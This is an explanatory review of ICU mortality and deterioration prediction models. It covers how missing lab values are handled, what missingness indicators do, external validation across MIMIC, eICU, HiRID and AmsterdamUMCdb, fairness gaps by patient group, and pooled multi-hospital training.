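Here *α* is the share of the group with a recorded value, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true values in the group, and *ρ* is the correlation between having a recorded value and the value itself. If doctors test the patients with high lactates, *ρ* is positive.

The variance is how much the unseen values differ among themselves, which no single filled-in number can remove. The squared term is the bias, the distance between the group's measured mean *m*₁ and its unmeasured mean *m*₀. It comes from the covariance between being recorded and the value, which equals both *α*(1 − *α*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) and *ρσ*√(*α*(1 − *α*)). Setting these equal gives

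*m*₁ − *m*₀ = *ρσ* / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

A weak correlation can cause substantial bias when few patients have the test. With *σ* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.1, the bias is 0.4 if half the group has a result and about 0.9 if only 5% do.

Suppose doctors test lactate only in the patients of one group who look very ill, so the tested patients have a mean of 4.0 millimoles per litre and the untested patients have a mean of 1.5. The mean of all recorded lactates in the hospital is 2.5. Filling in the missing values with the group's recorded mean gives a squared bias of (4.0 − 1.5)² = 6.25, while using the hospital mean gives (2.5 − 1.5)² = 1.0. If the untested values have a variance of 1, the mean squared errors are 7.25 and 2.0, so the group mean is far less accurate for this group, even though using it looks fairer.

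Now suppose the laboratory ran out of time to test some of these patients, and the untested ones have a mean of 3.5. The group mean adds a squared bias of 0.25 and the population mean still adds 1.0, so the group mean is better. The two methods tie when the untested patients average 3.25, halfway between the group mean of 4.0 and the population mean of 2.5.

The team sees 4.0 and 2.5 either way. To calculate *ρ*, it would need lactates for the untested patients, because every patient with a lactate in the file has the same value for "recorded", and a correlation can't be calculated for a value that never varies. Knowing *α* does not help, since a group can be missing 60% of its lactates for any reason. Only outside evidence, such as tests on leftover blood, can be used to estimate *ρ*.

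A larger error in the filled-in lactates, which is what the formula describes, does not always mean more missed deaths. When doctors test on suspicion, the group mean gives every untested patient a lactate of 4.0, so the model will tend to overestimate their risk. It would then miss fewer deaths among them but raise more false alarms. If the tested patients had lower lactates than the untested ones, the model would miss more deaths instead. A team therefore has to measure the effect on predictions directly.

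### Results by group in MIMIC-III

Jeanselme and colleagues compared four ways of handling missing values in their MIMIC-III models of death within a week. Group MICE with missingness indicators had an AUROC of 0.786, well above median filling (0.748), MICE (0.742) and Group MICE alone (0.738). The last three are too close to separate, given standard errors of about 0.01.

The MICE and Group MICE models ranked patients almost equally well, but Group MICE assigned Black patients to priority care half as often and doubled the gap in false negative rate. The only difference between the two is that the regressions in Group MICE included the patient's group. Statisticians recommend adding such variables because they make the missing-at-random assumption more plausible, but here the addition left Black patients worse off.

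A method can also help one group and harm another. Group MICE had the smallest false negative gap between women and men, but the largest gaps by insurance and ethnicity. Under every method, women were more likely than men to receive priority care, but the model missed a larger share of deaths among women. Jeanselme and colleagues warn that other datasets may show different patterns or no differences.

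### Why indicators work in one hospital and can fail in the next

The large gain from indicators in that experiment is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that a model could rank patients with an AUROC of 0.76 from measurement patterns alone. Clinicians test patients they worry about, so an indicator gives the model some information about their concern. Indicators remain useful as long as clinicians keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

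Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ICU patients, and doctors order a lactate test for the 300 who worry them. Of those 300, 60 die (20%). Of the 700 without a lactate test, 35 die (5%). A model whose only input is whether lactate was measured learns to predict a 20% risk of death for tested patients and 5% for untested ones. Two other hospitals have equally ill patients but different testing rules.

| Hospital | Patients with a lactate | Average predicted risk | Share who die |
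|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on suspicion (training hospital) | 300 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Tests everyone on admission | 1,000 | 20% | 9.5% |
| Has a laboratory with little capacity | 100 | 6.5% | 9.5% |

In the hospital that tests everyone, the model predicts twice the real risk and gives every patient the same prediction, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A real model would also use the lactate results and could correct part of the error. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes more generally that the timing and type of test orders vary between clinicians and places, and that calibration in particular can suffer severely.

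The pattern can also change within a hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicted bloodstream infections caused by central lines (catheters in large veins). Indicators generally beat the other methods on ranking and calibration, and took the least time to compute. But the article cautions that if managers began to judge nurses by whether they tick a box for each routine check, the nurses would tick it for everyone, and a blank would no longer carry information. The model may also change the pattern if doctors begin to order a test because the model uses the result.

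Leaving out the indicator does not fully solve this problem. If a team fills every missing lactate with 2.50, a flexible model such as a neural network can learn that patients with exactly 2.50 were not tested.

Another approach is to train a model to rely less on values that are often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) does this by adding a penalty during training. A decision tree, which splits patients by one variable at a time, might use blood pressure first and lactate only when the pressure is low, because nearly all of those patients have a lactate result. This works only if recorded values predict which others are missing. If lactate is missing in 60% of patients with no pattern, a tree that uses it for half of all patients will encounter a missing value in at least 30% of them. These models may also do worse than models that use missingness indicators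 when the gaps are informative, and a change in testing can harm them as well.

### An early test of indicators

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), trained the same neural network with and without missingness indicators on 48,336 records from two public competitions. They filled missing values with zero. For predicting death and length of stay, the training and test patients came from the same hospital. For predicting sepsis, they trained on one American hospital system and tested on another.

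| Task | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay (split at three days) | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

For sepsis at any time, the gain from indicators held at another hospital, and calibration improved too. This is evidence that indicators can work elsewhere. But the model used each patient's whole record, which can include tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. A bedside model has to make its prediction before doctors order those tests.

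The indicators did not help on the hourly task, which is closer to real use. The model with indicators flagged sepsis earlier but also raised more false alarms. The AUROC difference of 0.009 is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that the indicators made no difference to the ranking than that they harmed it.

Missing-value indicators improved predictions more for some age groups than for others. For length of stay, they raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.862 in patients aged 35 or under, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 in those aged 55 to 65. For death, they did not improve the AUROC in the youngest patients but raised it from 0.786 to 0.801 in those over 75. Singh and colleagues warn that models with indicators may pass on existing biases in care.

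They also cite the 2019 competition that supplied their sepsis data. The organisers withheld data from a third hospital system, and the entrants' models scored substantially lower on it. Scores dropped more for models with elaborate missing-value indicators, such as the time since the last test, than for models with simple indicators or none. The entries differed in many other ways, so this is at most weak evidence that the elaborate indicators caused the larger drop.

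In *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021) offer a useful way to organise such tests. They predict when a patient will need vasopressors, and divide the inputs into seemingly objective ones (vital signs and laboratory values) and more subjective ones, such as how recently staff took a measurement. A team can train a model with and without the subjective inputs and compare the two versions at another hospital.

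### Modelling test orders and survival together

In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) try to use the information in test orders without depending on one hospital's habits. They use "clinical presence shift" to mean a change in what staff record and when. The data can change in this way even when the patients and their illnesses stay the same, as in the three invented hospitals above.

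Their model, DeepJoint, reads a patient's laboratory results from the first day in the order in which they arrived, together with indicators and the time since the previous test. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary after each new result, condenses all this into a list of numbers. Three smaller networks then use the summary to predict:

- when the next test will take place,
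- which tests it will include,
- how long the patient will survive.

The model trains on all three predictions at once, so the summary has to describe both the patient's illness and the staff's behaviour. The extra tasks are meant to stop the model from relying on staff habits that happen to predict death in the training data.

A theorem from earlier work on neural networks gives some support. Each task's gradient measures how sensitive its prediction error is to the input. If the gradients are unrelated across *M* tasks, the expected damage from a small change in the input shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*, a reduction of about 42% with three tasks. If the gradients always move together, there is no reduction. The theorem covers only infinitesimally small changes, and Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that differences between real hospitals are unlikely to be that small.

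They tested the model on 31,692 patients and 21 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III. The database hides real dates but keeps the day of the week, and patients who did well had fewer tests if they had arrived at a weekend. They trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same held-out weekend patients. The *transfer loss* is the difference between the two models' scores on the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times. A smaller loss means the weekday model comes closer to matching the weekend model on weekend patients.

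| Method | What the model uses | Loss at 7 days | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | Results, indicators, timing, plus the extra tasks | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Feature | Results, indicators, timing | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Last | Latest results only | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Resample | Results averaged by hour | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Ignore | Results in order, no timing | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Count | Latest results and number of tests | 0.020 | 0.017 |
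| GRU-D | Results and indicators, with a memory that fades over time | 0.033 | 0.020 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the observation process makes models less transferable. Their table supports the weaker claim that methods ignoring it did not transfer better than the others, which contradicts a common reason for leaving indicators out. But Count and GRU-D, which use the observation process, had the largest overall losses, and the standard deviations, from 0.009 to 0.017, are about as large as the losses.

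The evidence for the extra tasks is even weaker. Feature, which receives the same inputs as DeepJoint but lacks the extra tasks, has the same overall loss. DeepJoint's loss is noticeably lower only at 30 days, 0.013 against 0.021, and even this difference is within the uncertainty. Weekends at one hospital are also a mild test, since the laboratory, the protocols and many of the staff stay the same. Until someone repeats the experiment across hospitals, adding indicators and timing to an ordinary model looks about as good as using the joint model and is much simpler.

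### Choosing a method in practice

No method is best for every cause of missing data, so a team has to check how much its results depend on the method it chooses.

1. *State the assumption for each important variable.* Ask the clinicians why they skip the test. "We skip lactate when the patient looks well" implies that the untested patients have lower values, so both the group mean and MICE will probably fill in values that are too high.
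2. *Run several methods on the same patients with the same model.* A reasonable set is the population mean, the group mean, MICE and Group MICE, each with and without indicators. Fit the imputation on the training data only, and fill blanks in the test data exactly as the hospital will at the bedside.
3. *Vary what the data cannot show.* Fill the missing lactates with 1.0, then 2.0, then 3.0, and see whether the predictions for any group change much. If they don't, the unknown *ρ* hardly matters for this variable.
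4. *Compare the results by group.* Report false negatives, false alarms and calibration, with the number of deaths in each group. Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, found in MIMIC-IV that the verdict on a fairness method can depend on which of these measures a study reports. They also found that results for one characteristic at a time, such as ethnicity, can hide different error rates in its subgroups by sex and insurance.
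5. *Repeat the comparison on several random splits of the data.* A team that picks the method with the smallest gap on a single test set with 20 deaths in the smallest group may be picking noise. If the ranking of the methods changes from split to split, report the range.
6. *Test a change in ordering.* Training on weekdays and testing on weekends costs nothing extra in MIMIC-III. If indicators lose their advantage there, they are unlikely to keep it at another hospital.

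After deployment, the hospital should track how often each test is missing. If the share of patients with a lactate measurement jumps from 40% to 90% after a new protocol, the model's missingness indicator no longer means what it did in training, and the team should recalibrate or retrain the model before staff rely on it again.

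## Testing a model at other hospitals and in each patient group

Most published scores come from patients held out of training but treated in the same units as the training patients. External validation tests the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Short of deploying the model, this is the best way to find out how well it would work there.

### How often researchers test elsewhere

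For *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues searched for every study before mid-December 2023 that used machine learning to predict the deterioration of ICU patients from routine records. Of the 572 they found, 84 (14.7%) included a test at another hospital. The share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% by 2023.

Of those 84 studies, 70 (83.3%) used data from MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other source. Only seven used AmsterdamUMCdb and three used HiRID. "Externally validated" therefore usually means that the model also worked reasonably well in one Boston hospital or in the American hospitals of one telehealth programme. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues advise choosing test hospitals to match the intended use. A model for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals, and a good result there would not show that it works in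 places with fewer resources.

On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052), and the loss exceeded 0.05 in 49.5% of cases. An earlier version of the review, *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2023), included only 39 validated studies and found the same average. The change varied widely, with one model losing 0.391 and another gaining 0.140.

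Moving a model to a new hospital should not improve its performance, and a large gain usually means that the new hospital's patients are easier to rank by risk. In the invented example below, a model sorts patients into three types and predicts each type's risk exactly at both hospitals.

| Type of patient | Predicted risk | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable after planned surgery | 1% | none | 1,000 patients, 10 die |
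| Moderately ill | 10% | 500 patients, 50 die | 500 patients, 50 die |
| Severely ill | 40% | 500 patients, 200 die | 500 patients, 200 die |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.70 at hospital A and 0.85 at hospital B. It is higher at B only because B has a thousand survivors who are easy to rank below the deaths, not because the model has more information about any patient there. The same effect can hide a real drop in performance if a model gets worse at a hospital where ranking is easier.

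As a remedy, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues propose also training a model on the new hospital's own patients and reporting its score. If the imported model scores 0.80 there, a local model's score of 0.81 means that little performance was lost in the move, while 0.90 means that a lot was lost, whatever the imported model scored at its original hospital.

AUROC can also understate how much worse a model performs at a new hospital. In the 2019 sepsis competition, AUROC generally fell only mildly at the unseen hospital system. But the organisers also used a score that rewarded alarms between 12 hours before and 3 hours after the onset of sepsis, and there the models scored worse than a model that never raised an alarm. The average loss of 0.037 may also be too low because teams that plan an external test may build more robust models than teams that don't.

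### When the second database is the same hospital

MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and its admissions from 2008 to 2012 are also in MIMIC-IV (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*). Every patient has a new number in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot match the two databases and remove the duplicates.

Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained a model on 20,058 MIMIC-IV patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and tested it on 11,475 such patients in MIMIC-III, where its AUROC was 0.743. During cross-validation, they used patient numbers to keep all of a patient's stays on the same side of each split. That works within MIMIC-IV but not between the two databases, and they describe no step that removes patients who appear in both before the final test.

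The overlap is probably large. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) lists about 40,000 admissions in the full MIMIC-III and 27,000 in the part that shares no patients with MIMIC-IV. If patients with atrial fibrillation follow the same pattern, about a third of the test patients were also in the training data. The model may have partly memorised their outcomes, which would raise the AUROC by an amount that can't be known without repeating the test. Nguyen and Mittal call their test "temporal" and warn that both databases come from a single centre, but a reader who sees only "external validation" in the abstract could miss this.

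One of two ways to remove the overlap is to restrict the test set by date. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, trained a mortality model on MIMIC-III and tested it on MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 onwards. They could not start in 2013 because MIMIC-IV gives dates only in three-year bands, one of which runs from 2011 to 2013. The AUROC was 0.861 in MIMIC-III and 0.864 in the later admissions.

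A date restriction removes every shared admission but may leave some shared patients. A patient admitted to the unit in 2009 and again in 2016 will still be in both the training and test data unless the team also drops MIMIC-IV patients with earlier admissions. That step would miss a patient admitted in 2005 and again in 2016, because MIMIC-IV has no record of the first visit.

The other way is to use Johnson and colleagues' CareVue subset, named after the charting software of the time. The MIMIC team can still link the two databases, so they kept the MIMIC-III stays from 2001 to 2008 and removed 6,636 people who also appear in MIMIC-IV. This prevents the same patient from appearing in both datasets, but it introduces a bias that Johnson and colleagues warn about. Only survivors can return, so the removal took out survivors and left all the deaths.

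Jagd and colleagues report a death rate of 11.9% in the subset, or about 3,200 deaths in 27,000 admissions. By a rough calculation, putting back 6,636 survivors with one admission each would lower the rate to about 9.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore seem to underestimate risk when tested on the subset. The team checked for returning patients against release 2.0 of MIMIC-IV, which ends in 2019, so a patient from 2005 who first came back in 2021 would be in both the subset and the current release.

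Removing the overlap makes the test honest, but it is still a test at the same hospital.

### One model for each of three databases

Jagd and colleagues used the CareVue subset for a cleaner comparison. They trained one model on MIMIC-III, one on MIMIC-IV and one on eICU, and tested each on all three. Each model was a transformer, a kind of neural network that learns which parts of its input to weigh against each other. The models predicted death in hospital from 52 variables recorded in the first 24 hours. The team prepared all the data in the same way.

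Each model did best on the database it was trained on. When tested on the other databases, the MIMIC-IV model had the smallest drop in AUROC, between 0.010 and 0.018, and the MIMIC-III model had the largest, between 0.041 and 0.048.

The second result seems odd because one of the MIMIC-III model's two tests was on later patients at its own hospital, yet its performance fell about as much with the change of years as with the change of hospital. Part of the reason may be that the Boston ICUs replaced their charting software in 2008, so a model trained on the subset had no training data from the new system. Yeo and colleagues, who found no loss in the same direction, trained on all of MIMIC-III, including four years of data from the new software. Their model also used 48 hours of data instead of 24, so the software is only a plausible explanation.

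The datasets also differ in size. The subset has 27,000 admissions, against 73,000 in the version of MIMIC-IV that Jagd and colleagues used and 200,000 in eICU, and they did not equalise the numbers. They compare each model's score on data from elsewhere with its score on data from its own source. That comparison mixes any drop in performance from moving the model with differences in how easy the patients are to rank, as between hospitals A and B above.

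They also drew a two-dimensional map of the three databases, in which similar patient records lie close together. The databases overlapped almost completely, but the models still lost accuracy, so overlap on such a map is not a substitute for testing the models.

### Hospitals outside the public databases

Tests at hospitals that share no public data are rarer and more informative. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV and the records of Dresden University Hospital in Germany to compare models built on external data with models built locally. The models predicted death, length of stay and readmission. Local models generally performed better when there were enough local patients to train them.

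Simpler models, such as generalised additive models, which fit one curve per input and add up the results, also transferred significantly better to the other hospital than the most complex models and needed much less local data. A simple model has fewer ways to learn local patterns, such as a lactate of exactly 2.50 meaning "not tested". TU Dresden's *New publication in Healthcare Management Science* (2026) adds that a hospital's managers can inspect the generalised additive models to find which clinical inputs make an imported model fail.

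According to HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model*, researchers at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a model from another site that predicts whether a patient will die or return to the ICU within seven days of leaving it. Of 10,052 patients discharged in 2018 and 2019, 577 died or returned within that time. The model's AUROC was 0.72 and its calibration was poor, although the two sites' patients were similar. Retraining raised the AUROC to 0.79.

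A large hospital should therefore probably train its own model, or at least retrain an imported one. A small hospital is better off importing a simple model and recalibrating it on its own patients. Either way, the hospital needs its own patient records with known outcomes, which the public databases cannot supply.

### Errors by group at ten American hospitals

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still miss more deaths in one group there. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, looked for this in eICU. (The experiment on missingness indicators was by a different Singh.) They worked as follows:

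1. They kept 70,126 of the 200,859 stays, after dropping readmissions, burns, stays outside a true ICU and a few other kinds.
2. They chose the ten hospitals with the most stays, each of which had at least 1,631.
3. At each hospital they trained a logistic regression on 1,631 stays to predict death in hospital. Its 14 inputs came from an older severity score, SAPS II, and covered the first 24 hours. Race was not an input.
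4. They tested each model on 1,631 stays from each of the other hospitals. The fixed number meant that a large hospital's model had no advantage from size alone.
5. They repeated all this with 100 random samples per pair of hospitals.

They measured calibration with the calibration slope, which comes from a regression of the real outcomes on the model's predictions, both on the log-odds scale, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest.

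They needed a cut-off to calculate the false negative rate, and used the test hospital's death rate. If 6% of patients died there, the model flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 6%. They then took the difference between African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and everybody else as the other.

| | Trained at one hospital, tested at another | Trained in one US region, tested in another |
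|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUROC from the training site | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Gap in false negative rate, ignoring its direction | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |

The figures are medians, with the middle half of the results in brackets. The median loss of AUROC was small, but it was 0.087 for the model trained on data from the hospital with the most stays. That hospital had an unusually low death rate, so its model had learned from unusual patients.

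The slopes matter more in patient care than they may seem to. If the slope is 0.853 and the model is otherwise right, 3.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% will die, as will 77% of those with a predicted risk of 80%. If the slope is 0.725, a quarter of the way up the range of slopes, 5.6% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% will die, nearly three times as many as predicted.

For the right-hand column, the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 stays from each. This removed almost all of the AUROC loss and most of the miscalibration. The training sample also tripled, so the improvement could have come from more varied hospitals, more patients, or both.

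### Why fairness needs its own check

Singh and colleagues treat the gap in false negative rates as a separate test, because hospitals where AUROC and calibration held up did not reliably have smaller gaps. They note that the TRIPOD statement, a widely used guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends tests in other places and periods, but that such guidance does not explicitly call for results by group.

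A model can also have a good AUROC and still miss deaths, as happened for group B in the ten-patient example. Nguyen and Mittal tested several models at a cut-off of 0.50, including a logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). These two had nearly the same AUROC, 0.701 and 0.699, but the logistic regression caught 99% of the deaths by flagging almost everyone, while the random forest caught none.

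The gaps between groups may arise because the same measurement means different things in different places. Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that infers from statistical patterns which variables directly influence others. It linked race directly to nine of the 14 inputs, including blood pressure and whether the patient came for planned surgery. Four of those nine were also directly linked to the hospital. They also measured how much the inputs differed between each pair of hospitals. This difference correlated only weakly with the accuracy lost when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other, so comparing inputs does not reliably predict where a model will fail.

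### What merging three groups hides

Singh and colleagues merged African American, Hispanic and Asian patients because the separate groups were too small, and acknowledge that this hides which of these groups a model performs badly for. A high miss rate in one group can also offset a low one in another. Suppose a model misses 50% of deaths among Black patients, 20% among Asian patients and 38% among White patients. At a hospital where 60 Black and 40 Asian patients died, it misses 30 + 8 = 38 of the 100 deaths in the merged group, the same rate as for White patients.

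The merged figure also changes with the mix of patients. With 20 Black and 80 Asian deaths, the same model misses 10 + 16 = 26 of the 100 deaths and appears to favour minority patients by 12 points. Some of the variation between the ten hospitals could come from differences in this mix, even if the model's miss rate for each group were the same everywhere. The comparison group is also a problem, because "everybody else" includes patients of unknown race.

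### How much of the gap could be chance

The gap of 0.093 is an absolute value, and the researchers found gaps in both directions. Chance alone produces absolute gaps, even when a model treats both groups the same. Assume a hospital where 6% of the 1,631 test patients die, which is about 100 deaths, of which 15 are in the merged minority group. Assume too that the model misses exactly 30% of deaths in each group in the long run. The standard error of the difference is

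√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/15 + 1/85)) ≈ 0.128,

and half of all random gaps will be larger than 0.67 times this, or 0.087. That is close to the median that Singh and colleagues observed. For a region with 5,000 test patients, the same assumptions give 45 and 255 deaths and a typical random gap of 0.050, slightly more than the observed 0.040.

The death rate is similar to that at these hospitals, but the share of minority patients and the 30% are guesses, so the match is only approximate. Even so, it suggests that the gap may have shrunk between hospitals and regions simply because the test sets were larger. Gaps that arose by chance would not vary with AUROC either.

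The researchers report one test against chance. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points in one direction, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. They give a p-value of 0.00001, but they calculated it by treating 100 random samples as separate tests. The samples draw on the same patients, so the p-value overstates the evidence, and the interval, which includes zero, is the better guide. Real gaps may well exist at these hospitals, but this design could not measure them precisely.

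### Groups with few deaths

The problem is severe at one of the ten hospitals, where only 74 patients (3.2%) were in the merged minority group. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, that would correspond to three to seven deaths.

The usual margin of error breaks down at such numbers. If the model catches all three deaths, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if three patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval behaves better. For a share *p* of *n* deaths missed, and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

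(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With no misses in three deaths, this gives a false negative rate anywhere from 0% to 56%.

Nguyen and Mittal did not evaluate racial groups separately in their study of atrial fibrillation, but they list the deaths in each group among their MIMIC-IV patients. Their model missed 52% of deaths on MIMIC-III at a cut-off chosen in advance. The table uses about that rate for every group as a realistic case.

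| Group | Deaths | Missed | 95% interval for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,179 | 613 | 49% to 55% |
| Black | 141 | 73 | 44% to 60% |
| Asian | 46 | 24 | 38% to 66% |
| Hispanic | 45 | 23 | 37% to 65% |
| Native American | 3 | 2 | 21% to 94% |

For Asian patients, the real rate could be 14 points better or worse than the rate in the table. The table includes every death in the cohort of 20,058 patients. A team can use all of those deaths only if cross-validation gives each patient a prediction from a model trained without that patient's data. A test set with a fifth of the patients would include nine deaths among Asian patients.

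Another 334 patients who died were of unknown race, more than the total number of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients who died (232). Patients of unknown race made up 18.6% of deaths but 10.6% of survivors. None of the intervals account for the uncertainty this adds, because the formula assumes that the recorded deaths in each group are a fair sample of all deaths in that group.

The calculation also runs backwards. To know a false negative rate of about 40% to within five points, a team needs

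0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 369 deaths

in the group. At a death rate of 6%, that is over 6,000 patients, far more than most hospitals could find in their smaller groups.

### A minimum set of results

A reader who wants to judge whether a model would work at another hospital, and for whom, needs at least the following:

- *Where and when the test patients were treated*, which release of the database the team used, and how it made sure that no patient was also in the training data. For MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV together, this means naming the CareVue subset or the exact date restriction.
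- *The number of patients and deaths in every group*, including those of unknown race. Merged groups should come with the separate counts.
- *AUROC at the training hospital and at the new one*, plus the AUROC of a model trained on the new hospital's own patients.
- *The calibration slope, and the average predicted risk next to the actual death rate*, overall and by group. A slope of 1 does not guarantee that the average is right.
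- *False negatives and false alarms by group, at a cut-off fixed before the test.* Singh and colleagues assumed that the test hospital's death rate was known beforehand. A hospital can do that with last year's rate, but a team that picks the cut-off after seeing the test results is tuning the model on the test.
- *How the team defined the outcome and filled in missing values at the new hospital.* Of the 84 externally validated studies in the review, 22 did not report how they handled missing data.
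- *Counts as well as percentages*, with an interval for each. "Missed 9 of 22" from one hospital and "missed 7 of 18" from another add up to 16 of 40. Two percentages without their counts cannot be combined, and for the smallest groups, adding up results from many hospitals may be the only way to reach 369 deaths.

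## Training on several hospitals

Training on whole US regions instead of single hospitals removed almost all of the AUROC loss seen when models were moved between eICU hospitals. Those hospitals had already reported their data in one format, but combining data from Boston, Bern and Amsterdam requires converting very different databases into a common format, which loses some information.

### Converting databases to one format

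Harmonisation is the mapping of variables, units and outcome definitions from several databases to a common format. A creatinine result has the code 50912 in MIMIC-IV, 20000600 in HiRID and any of three others in AmsterdamUMCdb, while eICU labels it "creatinine". Rockenschaub and colleagues converted these four databases with ricu, a free package for the statistics language R that stores such lists of codes:

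1. *Load each variable under all its codes, in one unit.* One milligram of creatinine per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre, so a missed conversion would turn a healthy value into an impossible one.
2. *Delete implausible values* and compare the rest between databases for systematic differences.
3. *Sort the measurements into hours.*
4. *Keep the variables that the databases have in common.* This left 52: age, sex, height, weight, seven vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, the oxygen share in the patient's air, and urine output.
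5. *Fill the blanks* with the last value, or with the training average if there was no earlier value, and add missingness indicators.

The third step reduces HiRID's heart rate from one value every two minutes to one an hour. The fourth loses more information. Rockenschaub and colleagues used no drugs, diagnoses or procedures, so their models received the same blood pressure input for a patient whose pressure was normal without treatment and for one who needed a vasopressor infusion to reach it. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) used 951 kinds of event from MIMIC-IV, but only 47 from eICU and 38 from HiRID after conversion.

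Drug data are hard to harmonise partly because hospitals have different treatment policies. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first large harmonised collection with core treatment variables in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024).

Outcome definitions can also differ between databases. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) combined nine databases, three of which rarely record urine output. Requiring a normal urine rate would have left almost no healthy patients in those three, so there they counted patients with low creatinine and no urine record as free of kidney injury. A patient with low creatinine whose urine output had stopped without anyone recording it would count as healthy.

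Unit errors also remain a risk. Londschien and colleagues give one kidney injury threshold as 4.0 millimoles of creatinine per litre, about 11 times the guideline's 4.0 milligrams per decilitre. The error is probably in the text and not in the code, but a reader who copied the rule would find hardly any cases.

### Four databases and three outcomes

*The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of pooled training on the four databases. It covers 334,812 ICU stays and three outcomes. One model predicted death in the ICU once per stay, after 24 hours. The others predicted every hour whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours.

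At the hospitals that supplied the training data, AUROC was 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. On a new database, AUROC fell by as much as 0.200.

The preprint by Rockenschaub and colleagues gives the score for every pair of databases, with slightly different figures from the journal version (its largest drop is 0.210). The table shows results for one of their three types of neural network. "Pooled" means the team trained on the three databases other than the test database.

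| Outcome | Tested on | Trained on the same database | Trained on one other database | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.753–0.825 | 0.827 |
| | HiRID | 0.859 | 0.746–0.808 | 0.785 |
| | eICU | 0.856 | 0.730–0.821 | 0.828 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.869 | 0.756–0.848 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.704–0.884 | 0.856 |
| | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.645–0.709 | 0.683 |
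| | eICU | 0.875 | 0.640–0.842 | 0.804 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.876 | 0.641–0.848 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.753 | 0.697–0.723 | 0.742 |
| | HiRID | 0.785 | 0.672–0.722 | 0.746 |
| | eICU | 0.741 | 0.597–0.697 | 0.711 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.657–0.764 | 0.787 |

The pooled model beat the best single-source model in six of the twelve rows and lost to it in the other six, so the two are roughly equal. This favors pooling, because nobody knows which single source is best before testing at the new hospital. For kidney injury in eICU, the Boston model scored 0.842, the Amsterdam model 0.675 and the Bern model 0.640. The pooled model scored 0.804, which is 0.038 below the Boston model and at least 0.129 above the other two.

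Pooling did worst on kidney injury, where pooled models always scored below the best model trained on a single source. The label may be the reason, because HiRID records the urine rate directly, while for the other three databases the team calculated it from volumes and times. Models trained on other databases scored at most 0.709 on HiRID, and the HiRID model scored at most 0.704 elsewhere. If the label means something different in HiRID, that would lower both sets of scores and make the labels inconsistent in any pool that included HiRID. The researchers did not test this explanation.

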